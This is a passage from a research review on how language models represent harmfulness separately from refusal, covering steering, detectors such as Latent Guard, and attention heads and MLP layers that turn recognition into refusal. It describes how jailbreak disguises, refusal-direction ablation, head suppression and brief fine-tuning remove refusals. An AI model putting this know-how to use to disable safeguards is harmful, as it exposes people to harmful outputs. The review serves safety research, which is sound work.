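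In this task, the question comes after the request. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, so changing the model's representation of the request was enough to reverse its verdict. When the model was answering requests instead, steering along the same kind of direction produced refusals. Both modes therefore seem able to draw on a common representation of harm. The gap between judging and answering could arise at later tokens, where the model uses that representation to produce either a verdict or a response.

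Zhao and colleagues applied the harmfulness and refusal directions differently. They added the refusal direction to every token of the prompt, including the question and the closing markers, because adding it to the request's tokens alone had almost no effect. The different results could therefore partly reflect where they added each direction. They also had to reword the question for different models, some of which ignored it and answered the original request. Two other wordings gave similar results in Qwen2, and Llama 3 showed the same pattern with a wording of its own.

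A random direction of the same length would have been a useful control, since any large enough change might disrupt a one-word reply. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ran a version of the test on newer models. Steering along a harm direction flipped 33 per cent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it flipped 23 per cent at first, but in a repeat that matched the size of the change to a random control, it flipped none and even pushed replies towards "safe". The causal evidence is therefore firmer for the Qwen models than for Llama.

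### Different kinds of harm

The harmfulness direction also varies with the type of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed the harmfulness and refusal directions separately for each risk category in CatQA, a data set of harmful questions sorted by subject. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.60 with those for the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction.

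The differences mattered in the reply inversion task. They took harmful requests from the hate, harassment and violence category and subtracted one harmfulness direction at a time. Using the best layer in each case, the share of "No" replies was:

| Direction subtracted | Replied "No" |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |

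The average direction reversed only about half of the verdicts, although one of the directions in the average reversed all of them. A test that uses a single harmfulness direction can therefore underestimate how much a model depends on its representation of harm. It can also miss kinds of harm that were rare in the requests used to find the direction.

Refusal also has more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 groups of refusals, including some where the model lacked an ability or the request was too vague, and found distinct directions. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to the rest, which fits the high similarity in CatQA, where every category concerns harm. Steering along any of the refusal directions gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Wollschläger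 and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. Harm and refusal can be represented separately even if neither corresponds to a single direction.

### Disguised requests at both positions

Zhao and colleagues then scored three kinds of disguised request: harmful requests with an added string of tokens, persuasive rewordings, and requests inserted into ready-made text. The strings and the ready-made text generally lowered the refusal score, but the harm score stayed high in some cases. Some persuasive rewordings made the harm score negative.

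Latent Guard's results show how often each pattern occurred. The test used only disguised requests that had succeeded against the model being tested, so each figure is the share of successful requests that still fell on the harmful side at the last instruction token.

| Disguise | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added string | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Persuasive rewording | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
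| Ready-made text | 100% | 100% | 53.5% |

The same disguise can weaken one model's recognition of harm and leave another's largely intact. Most persuasive rewordings remained on the harmful side in Llama 3 and Qwen2, so persuasion does not always hide harm. Other methods can hide it too, since almost half of the requests in ready-made text crossed to the harmless side in Qwen2.

These figures would be more convincing if the test also included harmless requests placed in the same ready-made text. If a model represents the ready-made text as harmful whatever request it contains, Latent Guard would flag every such prompt and still score 100 per cent here. Luo and colleagues found the same problem with encoded prompts. The last instruction token may also belong to the ready-made text rather than the original request, so the score may partly reflect the added text.

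#### What the earlier plots show

These results suggest that the final-layer plots by Ding and colleagues show the model about to accept the disguised requests, not necessarily failing to recognise the harm. Using an earlier layer would not remove the ambiguity, because in Llama 3 and Qwen2, from early layers on, the states at the last prompt token group by whether the model refuses.

If language models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, two earlier results that seem to conflict can both be right. Zou and colleagues found that a representation of harmfulness barely changed when specially optimised strings were added to requests. Arditi and colleagues appended one such string to 128 harmful requests in Qwen 1.8B, and the hidden state's similarity to the refusal direction at the last token fell to about the level of harmless requests. With random strings of the same length, the similarity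 stayed high.

A particular disguise may also reduce the model's recognition of harm, as happened with the persuasive rewordings and in the Qwen2 results. Each case therefore needs a measurement at the last instruction token as well.

### Latent Guard as a detector

Latent Guard scores a request while the model processes it, using reference points computed from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, so it needs no separate safety model. Zhao and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3, a model of eight billion parameters that Meta trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard caught at most 17.8 per cent of the successful persuasive rewordings, far fewer than Latent Guard. Latent Guard also correctly classified 78.5 to 100 per cent of the harmless requests that the models had refused, compared with 50 to 84.4 per cent for Llama Guard. It did worse than Llama Guard most clearly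 on requests in ready-made text with Qwen2, where it caught 53.5 per cent and Llama Guard caught 91.4.

It did much worse on unfamiliar text. ToxicChat contains both safe and unsafe messages from real users, so it measures false alarms as well as detections.

| Detector | Flagged among unsafe messages | Flagged among safe messages | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.2% | 7.4% | 39.8 |
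| Latent Guard, Llama 2 | 72.7% | 64.7% | 8.0 |
| Latent Guard, Llama 3 | 31.7% | 16.5% | 15.2 |
| Latent Guard, Qwen2 | 34.0% | 19.9% | 14.1 |

On a second dataset, which OpenAI released to test content moderation, Latent Guard caught 80 to 94 per cent of the unsafe items in each category with Llama 2, but only 20 to 53 per cent with Llama 3 and Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 generalises better because its harmfulness directions for different categories are more alike. The ToxicChat results suggest a simpler explanation, that the Llama 2 version flags most unfamiliar text, whether or not it is safe.

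Adding a few examples from the new collection, such as 50 sexual texts, raised detection to between 80 and 100 per cent in all three models. The published results for that test cover only unsafe categories, so they don't show whether false alarms also rose. Much of the collection is statements rather than requests. A score that works on requests may measure how closely a text resembles the harmful requests used to build it, and a hateful statement can be harmful without resembling those requests.

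### Harm scores after further training

Further training on a small number of examples can undo an open-weight model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 pairs of harmful requests and compliant responses. The models began to accept harmful requests that were not in the training data, but the average Δ_harm for those requests hardly changed. This fits Llorente-Saguer's results for models without a refusal direction.

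The last prompt token also kept some information about harm. After the training, Zhao and colleagues computed the difference between the hidden states at that token for harmless requests and for harmful requests that the model now accepted. Steering along this difference still made models refuse harmless requests at a high rate, though slightly less often after training on more examples. The model accepted both groups of requests, so they should not have differed in this way if the token recorded only whether the model was about to accept. A weakened refusal signal may have survived the training, even though it no longer determined the response.

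Zhao and colleagues also cite a comparison with a different result. Siu and colleagues (2025) found that the difference at the last prompt token between *refused* harmful and *refused* harmless requests may not produce refusals effectively, which supports the view that this position mainly encodes refusal. Together, the two results suggest that the model tends to encode harmfulness at one token and refusal at the other, but that the division is not strict. Zhao and colleagues also write that the two may be interleaved.

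Models may also represent harm and refusal separately because they learn them at different stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson followed OLMo-3-7B, whose developer, Ai2, publishes versions from throughout training. A set of directions separating moral from neutral text was nearly in its final form by the end of pretraining (when a model learns to predict text), with a cosine similarity that had risen from 0.869 to 0.999. Later training rotated these directions by about 40 degrees but did not rebuild them. The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model. That is above the 0.07 expected by chance, so a weak forerunner existed, but most of the direction came from later training.

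### Safety decisions in the template region

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) call the dependence of refusal on the closing markers template-anchored safety alignment. They argue that when models make safety decisions, they rely too heavily on information gathered in the template region, the fixed text between the user's request and the response. They report the pattern in a range of safety-trained models and connect it to the success of disguised requests. In their experiments, separating the safety mechanism from the template region reduced this vulnerability.

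Their account explains how a model could represent a request as harmful at the request's last token and still accept it. The information has to reach a few later marker tokens, which are the same in every conversation, and disguising the request may interfere with that step. Refusals fell when Zhao and colleagues deleted these markers, which is consistent with this account, but some refusals remained, so refusal depends only partly on the markers.

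Reblitz-Richardson measured how much the hidden states vary at the control token from which the model moves on to its answer. The measure is the participation ratio:

PR = (λ1 + λ2 + … + λn)² / (λ1² + λ2² + … + λn²)

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. If the variance is spread equally over 15 components, PR is 15, and if one component dominates, PR is close to 1. It was 14.7 in OLMo-3-7B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with more than 33 in all three models at tokens with varied content. Some narrowing is to be expected at a token that is identical in every prompt. Still, a verdict and a refusal both have to pass through states that vary in relatively few ways.

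### What the refusal decision draws on

If refusal used everything a model represents about right and wrong, a disguised request would have to hide all of it to avoid being refused. Reblitz-Richardson tested how much of it refusal uses, mainly in OLMo-3-7B. He built pairs of similar requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's funds and one about handling them honestly. He then copied internal states from the run on one request into the run on the other and measured how far this moved the state at the control token along two directions, the refusal direction and one that separates approving from disapproving moral judgements.

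He repeated the interchange while copying only the part of the state that lay along k directions from moral and neutral texts. The transfer coefficient compares this with the full interchange:

R(k) = (movement after copying k directions) / (movement after copying everything)

In the first 23 pairs, for example, the full interchange moved the state by 0.083 along the refusal direction. Copying only a single harm direction moved it by 0.026, so the coefficient for harm was about 0.31. For refusal over all 42 pairs, and for moral judgement, the results were:

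| What the interchange copied | Effect on refusal | Effect on moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 moral direction | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3 moral directions | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 8 moral directions | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 16 moral directions | 0.24 | 0.66 |

Copying more than three directions did not further increase the effect on refusal, which levelled off at roughly the effect of the single harm direction (0.33 over all pairs). The effect on moral judgement kept growing. Copying random directions had almost no effect on either. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo uses a perception of harm, while moral judgement draws on a much broader set of moral information.

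The figures do not fully support the conclusion. The harm direction accounts for a third of the effect that the difference between paired requests has on refusal, and most of the other two-thirds lies outside the 16 moral directions too. The results show that broad moral content adds little to refusal in this model, but they do not identify most of what refusal depends on. Some of the remainder could be harm that a single direction fails to capture, given how much harmfulness directions differ by subject in Qwen2.

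The difference between refusal and judgement is also uncertain. For 16 directions, the 95 per cent interval for refusal (0.13 to 0.41) is below the estimate of 0.66 for judgement, but the interval for a direct test of the difference (−0.07 to 0.39) includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that settling the question would take about 140 pairs. He also measured movement along internal directions, not changes in responses. In a test of graded severity, OLMo refused only about 17 per cent of even the most harmful requests, so there was little refusal behaviour to change.

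The result suggests a possible explanation for why models can judge a request harmful and still answer it. Disguising a request might weaken the narrow cue that refusal depends on but leave enough other information for the model to judge the request correctly. However, the pairs contained no disguised requests, and judging a character's conduct in a story is a different task from labelling a request harmful. Repeating the interchange with disguised requests and the question from the reply inversion task would test the idea directly.

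When Reblitz-Richardson erased the refusal direction from OLMo's parameters, refusals of harmful requests fell from 57.5 per cent to zero, while accuracy on 48 moral judgements rose from 75 to 79 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same erasure reduced refusals only from 90 to 47.5 per cent, and accuracy on moral judgements fell from 75 to 60 per cent, far more than after random changes of the same size. In the interchange test, broad moral content also affected Llama's refusal about as much as its judgement, with coefficients of 0.85 and 0.79. Refusal and moral judgement therefore appear to share more of their mechanism in Llama than in OLMo.

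## How attention heads and MLP layers turn recognition into refusal

If a model represents harmfulness separately from refusal, some part of its computation has to turn the first into the second. According to the routing hypothesis, the model first detects that a request concerns something sensitive, and a separate step, learned after pretraining, then determines whether it refuses, evades or answers normally. Disguising a request might interfere with that later step. When asked to judge whether a request is harmful, the model might report what it has detected without using that step.

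Several papers from 2026 look for the components that turn recognition into refusal, and they differ on how many there are. They studied how models respond to requests, and none tested whether judging mode bypasses the routing step.

### Detection, routing and output

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) divides the process into three stages. Detection means that a linear probe can read the concept from the hidden states. Routing is the learned process that links a detected concept to a kind of response, and output is the response itself. Frank infers routing from its effects, reasoning that an intervention that changes the response but leaves detection intact must have changed something in between. He does not claim that routing happens in one particular place.

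The study's test case was political censorship in nine open-weight models. Asked the same sensitive questions in Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda 94 per cent of the time, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately 88 per cent of the time. Probes could pick out the sensitive questions in both models.

A linear classifier can fit any labels when it has 48 prompts and thousands of numbers in each hidden state, so high accuracy alone means little. Frank's probes reached 100 per cent even after he shuffled the labels. He therefore trained each probe on all but one political topic and tested it on the one he left out. At the best layer of each of eight models, average accuracy on the omitted topics was between 94 and 100 per cent.

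Frank then ablated the political direction in four models, and all four stopped refusing. He concludes that in three of them the ablation removed the censorship and left accurate answers, but human ratings for those three show only a small change. Between the 32 responses rated from before the ablation and the 32 from after it, accurate responses rose from 15 to 17 and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. In the fourth model, Qwen3-8B, only about 1 in 100 responses was accurate after the ablation, and many described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen Square. The direction in that model evidently carried knowledge of the topic as well as a link to refusal. The ablation therefore damaged detection, which Frank's definition of routing requires to stay intact.

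Frank's example of detection without routing is 01.AI's Yi-1.5-9B. Probes detected political content in Yi, but it refused none of the English prompts and only about 6 per cent of the Chinese ones. Its political direction had almost no similarity to the direction separating harmful from harmless requests (a cosine of at most 0.06). Frank concludes that post-training never gave Yi a policy for acting on what it detects.

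The case illustrates the hypothesis well but is weak evidence for it. The cosine was just as low in Qwen3-8B, which refused a quarter of the Chinese prompts, so a low value does not show that routing is missing. Yi is not among the eight models in the test on unseen topics, and Frank excluded it from his main results because of data quality problems. A lack of refusals does not rule out routing either. Frank found that the newer Qwen3.5 models no longer refused political questions but gave heavily slanted answers, and his scores for slanted answers do not cover Yi.

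### A gate head and its amplifiers

Frank (2026, *How Alignment Routes*) looks for the components that do the routing. The most detailed analysis is of Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 attention heads. Frank gave the model 120 pairs of questions. In each pair, one question was politically sensitive in China and the other was a close parallel, such as questions about Tiananmen Square and the Berlin Wall in 1989.

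He proposes that a detection signal forms at layers 15 and 16. A "gate" head in layer 17 (L17.H17) responds to it and triggers later "amplifier" heads. These are mainly in layers 22 and 23 and strengthen the push towards refusal. Alongside these heads, MLP layers carry more of the signal. The gate attends mostly to the sensitive word on sensitive questions, and to punctuation on the parallel questions. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position tokens, which fits the idea that they respond to a signal from earlier layers and not to the topic itself.

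Four methods support this account. Frank began with direct logit attribution, which measures how much a head contributes to the opening word of the response without going through later components:

contribution = x·(u_refusal − u_answer)

He calculated each head's contribution by applying the earlier log-odds formula to x, the rescaled vector that the head adds at the last prompt token. The formula compared refusal with the first word of an ordinary answer. He then subtracted each head's contribution on the parallel question from its contribution on the sensitive one. Most of the top-ranked heads were near the end of the network, and L17.H17 ranked 292nd.

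He next intervened on one head at a time, subtracting five times the head's component along the detection direction. This reversed the component and made it four times as large. For each pair, he took the model's answer to the parallel question and measured how much more likely the intervention made that answer after the sensitive question. An amplifier, L22.H7, had the largest effect, closing 8.8 per cent of the gap in likelihood between the two questions. L17.H17 came sixth, at 1.8 per cent.

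The third method was interchange. Let ℓ be the average negative log-probability per token of the answer to the parallel question, so that a higher ℓ means a less likely answer. Then

gap = ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(parallel)

necessity = [ℓ(sensitive) − ℓ(sensitive, with the head's output from parallel)] / gap

sufficiency = [ℓ(parallel, with the head's output from sensitive) − ℓ(parallel)] / gap

If ℓ is 3 for the sensitive question and 1 for the parallel one, the gap is 2, and a swap that lowers the 3 to 2.5 removes a quarter of it, so the necessity is 25 per cent. L17.H17 had a necessity of 1.1 per cent and a sufficiency of 0.3 per cent, the strongest combination among the heads that Frank tested. None of 10,000 random reshufflings of the signs in the data matched it, so the effect is unlikely to be chance, but swapping the gate left almost 99 per cent of the gap in place. Frank tested only the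 ten heads that had done best under the previous method, so one of the other 1,142 could be a better candidate.

The last method was knockout, which sets the gate's output to zero and measures the effect on later heads. This reduced the direct contribution to refusal in five of six later heads and increased it in the sixth. On a smaller set of 20 pairs, knocking out the gate weakened the later heads by 10.5 per cent on average, compared with 3.9 per cent for ten random heads at similar depths. The gate's effect was larger than a typical head's but not exceptional, since one of the random heads reached 7.7 per cent.

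The MLP paths may matter more than the gate. They supplied about 23 per cent of the direct contribution to refusal across the 120 pairs and about 61 per cent when all the prompts concerned one topic. In a version of the interchange test that measured movement along the detection direction, the leading MLP layers scored between 5.2 and 8.7, and the gate scored about 2. An MLP layer is much larger than an attention head, so some difference is expected. Frank has not worked out what the MLPs compute.

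Qwen3-8B also rarely refused these questions. An automated count found 9 refusals in 120, eight of them about Tiananmen Square. For most pairs, the experiments therefore measured a difference between two kinds of answer, so the evidence from this model does not establish that the result is a refusal circuit.

#### Changing heads and counting refusals

Frank tested actual refusals of harmful requests in Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. The proposed gate in this model is in layer 13. Human raters who did not know which heads he had changed scored 33 responses for each condition.

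| Heads changed in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate head | 32 |
| Five heads in layer 13 | 30 |
| Seven heads in layer 16 | 30 |
| Ten leading heads from several layers | 8 |
| An earlier selection of 26 heads | 14 |

Changing the gate alone had no clear effect on refusals, while changing ten heads across several layers removed three-quarters of them. There was no control with ten random heads, but the weaker result for 26 heads suggests that the choice of heads matters more than the number. In Gemma-2-2B, a similar intervention on a group of heads only reduced refusals from 30 out of 30 to 29, even though knocking out that model's gate had weakened some of its later heads.

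Frank also used encoded text to examine what happens when a signal forms too late for the gate. In Phi-4-mini, encoding harmful requests weakened the detection signal by 88 per cent at its peak layer, and swapping the gate's output then had about 99 per cent less effect. Probe scores for the encoded requests rose above those for harmless ones in layers after the gate. This could mean that the model processed the requests' meaning too late, though Frank notes that the rise might only reflect decoding.

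Copying the gate's output from the plain version of each request into the encoded run raised an automated count of refusals from 0 to 58 out of 120. This suggests that the gate's signal can trigger refusals if it is present at the right layer. The same procedure produced no refusals in Qwen3-8B, even with ten heads, but that model had refused only nine of the plain requests. Unlike with most disguises, the models mainly treated the encoded text as a puzzle, so they often gave no harmful answer even when they did not refuse.

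### What post-training adds

If routing is learned after pretraining, a base model, which has only learned to predict text, should detect harm but not turn that detection into refusal. The instruction-tuned model that developers make from it should do both. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

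They examined updates, the vectors that each layer's attention heads (taken together) and MLP add to the hidden state. To measure recognition, they trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts using one update at a time. To measure refusal, they treated the hidden state at each layer as if it were the final one and compared the resulting scores z for two sets of words:

refusal score = log(sum of exp(z) over refusal words) − log(sum of exp(z) over compliance words)

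A module's refusal writing is the change its update makes to this score. Suppose an MLP raises the score from −1 to 2 on a harmful prompt and from −4 to −3.5 on a harmless one. Its refusal writing is 3 on the harmful prompt and 0.5 on the harmless one, so its harm-selective writing, the difference between the two, is 2.5. Taking the difference removes any push towards refusal that applies to every prompt. Ding and colleagues' experiment with a judging instruction did not rule out such a push.

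Attention updates separated harmful from harmless prompts better than MLP updates in all 36 models, especially in early layers. Post-training did not systematically improve this separation for either component, but it had a much larger effect on how much they moved the hidden state toward refusal. The net contribution from MLPs increased in all 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, and it exceeded the contribution from attention in every instruction-tuned model.

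| Measure of refusal writing | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive MLP writing in the last quarter of the layers | 23% | 64% |
| Negative writing divided by positive, MLP | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Negative writing divided by positive, attention | 1.66 | 1.20 |
| Writing towards refusal words relative to control words, MLP | 1.10 | 4.20 |
| Writing towards refusal words relative to control words, attention | 0.77 | 1.63 |

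The ratio of negative to positive writing measures how much of a module's contribution to the refusal score cancels out. After post-training, negative writing in some MLP layers typically cancelled about a third of the positive writing in others. Attention's ratio stayed above 1, so its net direct effect on the refusal score tended to be negative. The last two rows show that the extra writing favoured refusal words over other vocabulary.

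This comparison of base and instruction-tuned models is the best evidence so far that post-training builds the link between recognizing harm and refusing, not the recognition itself. Weng and colleagues used a chat template only for the instruction-tuned models, which may have affected the result. However, the increase in MLP writing persisted when they repeated the comparison in six model pairs with the same input and position.

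The refusal score is harder to interpret because it can register a decision only once the hidden state favours particular words. A middle layer could determine whether the model refuses in a form that the score does not capture, and late MLPs could then turn that decision into an opening word. The late MLPs would then contribute most of the refusal score without determining whether the model refuses. Frank's gate shows that this is possible, since its direct contribution to the opening word is below 1 per cent.

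#### Swapping updates and restoring the MLPs

In one experiment, Weng and colleagues paired harmful prompts with harmless ones and copied a single attention or MLP update from one run into the other, at the last position before the response. Copying an update from a harmful prompt into a harmless one generally raised the final refusal score, and copying in the other direction generally lowered it. Changing an MLP update also changed how much its own layer contributed to refusal. Changing an attention update had little effect on the MLP in the same layer, so attention probably influences refusal through several later layers.

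The other intervention tested that route. It had three steps:

1. Run a harmless prompt, but replace the attention updates in a chosen set of layers with those from a matched harmful prompt.
2. Repeat the run, and this time also reset the MLP updates in chosen later layers to their values from the unmodified harmless run.
3. Compare the final refusal scores, and count the refusals.

If attention affects refusal through those MLPs, resetting the MLPs should undo much of the change. The table shows how many of 100 harmless prompts the models refused with their written reasoning turned off.

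| Model | Unmodified | Attention from harmful prompts | Same, with later MLPs reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 11 | 39 | 14 |
| Gemma4-12B | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 29 | 31 |

The prediction held in three of the four models. It also held in the opposite direction in Gemma4-12B, where swapping in attention updates from harmless prompts raised compliance with harmful requests from 4 to 22 out of 100, and resetting the MLPs brought it back to 5. In Qwen3.5-9B, the swapped attention updates changed almost nothing, so there was little for the MLPs to pass on. The effects on responses were also small in the models that Weng and colleagues tested with reasoning turned on.

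Resetting any later component might weaken the effect of an earlier change, so the experiment compared MLP and attention updates at the same later layers, using new prompts. Resetting the MLPs removed between 27 and 83 per cent of the effect on the refusal score. Resetting attention removed 19 per cent in Gemma4-12B and increased the effect in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. The effect therefore depends more on later MLPs than on later attention.

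It is less clear that the effect of harmful attention updates on harmless prompts runs through particular MLP layers. In Gemma4-12B, resetting the chosen layers removed 82 per cent of the effect, but resetting a random set of later MLP layers removed nearly as much, 74 per cent. The difference was much larger in Qwen3-8B, where resetting the chosen layers removed 65 per cent and resetting random ones removed 30 per cent.

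#### Where different disguises interfere

Weng and colleagues used the two measurements to compute a perception score from attention and a decision score from MLPs for disguised requests in three models. Requests from ReNeLLM had the lowest perception scores, fairly low decision scores and the highest success rate. Requests from AutoDAN and PAIR, another automatic method, had higher perception scores, but the MLPs still wrote little refusal signal. For requests with optimised strings of tokens, the MLPs wrote almost as much refusal signal as for plain harmful requests, and these requests succeeded less often.

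The 500 requests that Ding and colleagues used to measure the discrimination-generation gap also came from ReNeLLM. The low perception scores suggest that this gap may arise partly because models recognize harm only weakly when answering, and not only because they fail to act on that recognition. However, the scores are averages for groups of requests, and the comparison did not include harmless requests in the same disguises.

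The two scores contain different information. Weng and colleagues used them to decide, for each prompt, whether to add a reminder about safety, helpfulness or both. The average rate across three kinds of error, including harmful answers and needless refusals, was 30 per cent with both scores, 35 per cent with the decision score alone and 38 per cent with the perception score alone.

### Heads that a disguise suppresses

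Disguising a harmful request might work by suppressing particular attention heads. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* tests this in Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B and describes two types of head. Adversarially Compromised Heads (ACHs) push the model towards refusal on plain harmful requests, but much less when a disguise succeeds. Safety-Aligned Heads (SAHs) become more active under a successful disguise.

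To classify the heads, the researchers traced a middle-layer refusal direction backwards through the attention heads of earlier layers. This gave each head its own direction, and the head's score for a prompt was the dot product of its output with that direction at the end of the prompt. They collected scores for harmless requests, harmful requests that the model had refused, and disguised versions of those same requests that had succeeded. They then measured how far two sets of scores overlapped:

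overlap = area under the lower of the two distribution curves

An overlap of 1 means the distributions are identical, and 0 means they share no values. A head passed the first test if its scores for plain harmful and harmless requests overlapped by less than 0.5. It passed the second if its scores for plain and disguised harmful requests also overlapped by less than 0.5. A head that passed both tests counted as an ACH if the disguise lowered its average score and as an SAH if the disguise raised it. Of the 416 heads in the first 13 layers of Llama-3-8B, 21 were ACHs and 17 were SAHs. More than 60 per cent of the ACHs were in the first four layers, and most of the SAHs were in layers 5 to 12.

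The researchers then suppressed ACHs while the models processed plain harmful requests, almost all of which they normally refused. Llama-3-8B answered 95 per cent of the requests with eight ACHs suppressed and 99.5 per cent with all 21 suppressed, but only 4 per cent with 21 random heads suppressed. Llama-2-7B answered 83.7 per cent with all 20 ACHs suppressed, compared with 10.2 per cent with random heads suppressed.

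The paper calls this ablation, but the intervention subtracted a multiple of each head's refusal direction from its output. This is closer to steering, because it can make a head's output work against refusal instead of contributing nothing. The experiment shows that steering a few heads is enough to prevent refusal, but not that real disguises succeed this way, as the researchers acknowledge.

The evidence about SAHs is weaker. The researchers suppressed them during disguised requests and measured activity in the middle layers, but not the models' responses. In Llama-3-8B, disguising harmful requests reduced average activity by 28 per cent, from 0.0086 to 0.0062. Suppressing SAHs reduced it by a further 14 per cent, to 0.0053.

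It is also doubtful that SAHs respond to harm. The researchers traced the scores back to individual tokens and found that the words of the original harmful request contributed little to the scores of either type of head. The text of the disguise lowered ACH scores by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised SAH scores by about as much. The researchers did not test disguised harmless requests, so SAHs may be responding to the disguise alone. Their classification also leaves out MLPs, both as a source of refusal and as part of the path along which the direction travels backwards.

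### Is refusal concentrated in a few heads?

Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal in OLMo-3-7B depends on many more components than the findings of a gate head and a set of eight decisive heads suggest. He measured how specifically each head writes the refusal decision at the control token just before the response. The leading head accounted for 11.7 per cent of the total, the top ten for 45 per cent, and the top 67 for 80 per cent. MLPs supplied 38 per cent of everything written at that token. None of the top ten heads simply copied a harm signal.

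Differences between models could explain part of the disagreement, but probably not most of it. Reblitz-Richardson also found a distributed pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, with 30 per cent of the writing from MLPs. That model is closely related to Llama-3-8B, in which suppressing eight heads prevented almost all refusals.

The definition of a gate matters more. Frank uses the word for a component that helps start a process in later layers but does not determine the response by itself. When he measured direct contributions to refusal in Qwen3-8B, he too found them spread over many heads, and the gate ranked low among them. Ranking heads by direct contribution, as was done for OLMo, could therefore miss a gate. The two findings are compatible because one concerns where a signal starts and the other concerns how many heads carry it.

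A small share of the writing can also have a large effect on behaviour, because a slight preference for one opening word over another can decide whether the model refuses. Suppose a refusal leads an ordinary answer by 2 on the log-odds scale, with refusal heads contributing +6 and everything else −4. Removing heads that supply 45 per cent of the +6 lowers the total by 2.7, to −0.7, which makes the ordinary answer about twice as likely as the refusal. Removing ten heads could therefore be enough to eliminate most refusals, as in Phi-4-mini, even if more than half of the writing came from elsewhere. The ACH intervention needs even fewer heads because it adds a push in the opposite direction.

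Differences in method may also explain why two studies disagree about MLPs. Weng and colleagues found that MLPs write more of the refusal than attention does, whereas Reblitz-Richardson found that attention writes the larger share, 62 per cent in OLMo and 70 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. He defines refusal by a direction in hidden-state space and reads the decision in Llama at layer 16, halfway through the network. Weng and colleagues define it by refusal words and count every layer. They found most of the writing in the last quarter of the network, which his measure would leave out because MLPs there cannot affect a state at layer 16.

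Differences in measurement and definition can therefore explain most of the conflict, but nobody has confirmed this by applying the methods to the same model. Running Frank's interchange and knockout tests on OLMo would show whether it has a gate. Applying Reblitz-Richardson's ranking to Qwen3-8B, with harmful requests in place of political questions, would show whether its refusals are as widely spread as OLMo's.

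### A stricter test for claims about heads

Even a head with a measurable effect may not do what researchers say it does. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence:

- Necessity: removing the head damages the behaviour.
- Decodability: a probe can read the relevant information from the head's output.
- Repair: after the head's removal, restoring its own output in the same prompt undoes the damage.
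- Transfer: moving its output into a different prompt carries the proposed function with it.

Quirke tested heads in three models of seven or eight billion parameters on arithmetic, comparisons, dates, times and properties of digits. Removing five heads from Qwen2.5-7B damaged its calculations with clock times. Probes could read task information from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage. By the usual standards, this evidence shows that the head helps the model choose between adding and subtracting.

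Quirke then copied the head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.21, but the rise was 1.34 when the output came from a prompt with the same operation as the target. The effect came from general context that the head carried over from the other prompt, not from the choice of operation. He ran the full transfer test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and none showed a clean transfer.

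The method can detect transfer, since it recovered internal states that earlier research had shown to be reusable, but it did so only in prompts that left the task open. Quirke therefore does not rule out that some heads carry a reusable computation. His tasks did not include refusal, so this section uses the test as a standard of evidence.

| Result | Necessity | Decodability | Repair | Transfer |
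|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate head in Qwen3-8B | Small effect | Yes | Not tested | Tiny effect between plain questions, no refusals when copied into encoded ones |
| ACHs in Llama-3-8B | Strong effect when pushed against refusal | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| SAHs in Llama-3-8B | Effect on later activity only | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Attention updates in Gemma4-12B | Yes, for some refusals | Yes | Not tested | Yes, but without a key control |

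No result fully passes the test. Swapping attention updates comes closest because it changed what the models wrote. In Gemma4-12B it did so in both directions, which random damage would be unlikely to do. The experiment still needs a control that swaps updates between two harmless prompts. If that also raised refusals, the cause would be the use of updates from another prompt, not the harm in that prompt. Because the updates combine all the heads in several layers, even a full pass would not show what any single head does.

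The strongest evidence that a single head can transfer refusal to another prompt comes from restoring the gate in Phi-4-mini, where copying its output into encoded requests coincided with 58 refusals. This result still needs human scoring and a comparison in which the copied output comes from a harmless request. The individual heads in OLMo can't be compared on this point because Reblitz-Richardson's ranking measures how much each head writes, not whether it can carry a refusal into another prompt.

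A repair test would do the most to strengthen the ACH account. Researchers could take disguised requests that the model answers, restore the ACHs' activations to their values on the plain versions, and count refusals. If refusals returned, and restoring random heads did not have this effect, that would show that suppressing the ACHs is part of how the disguises work.

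## What happens to the harm signal while the response is written

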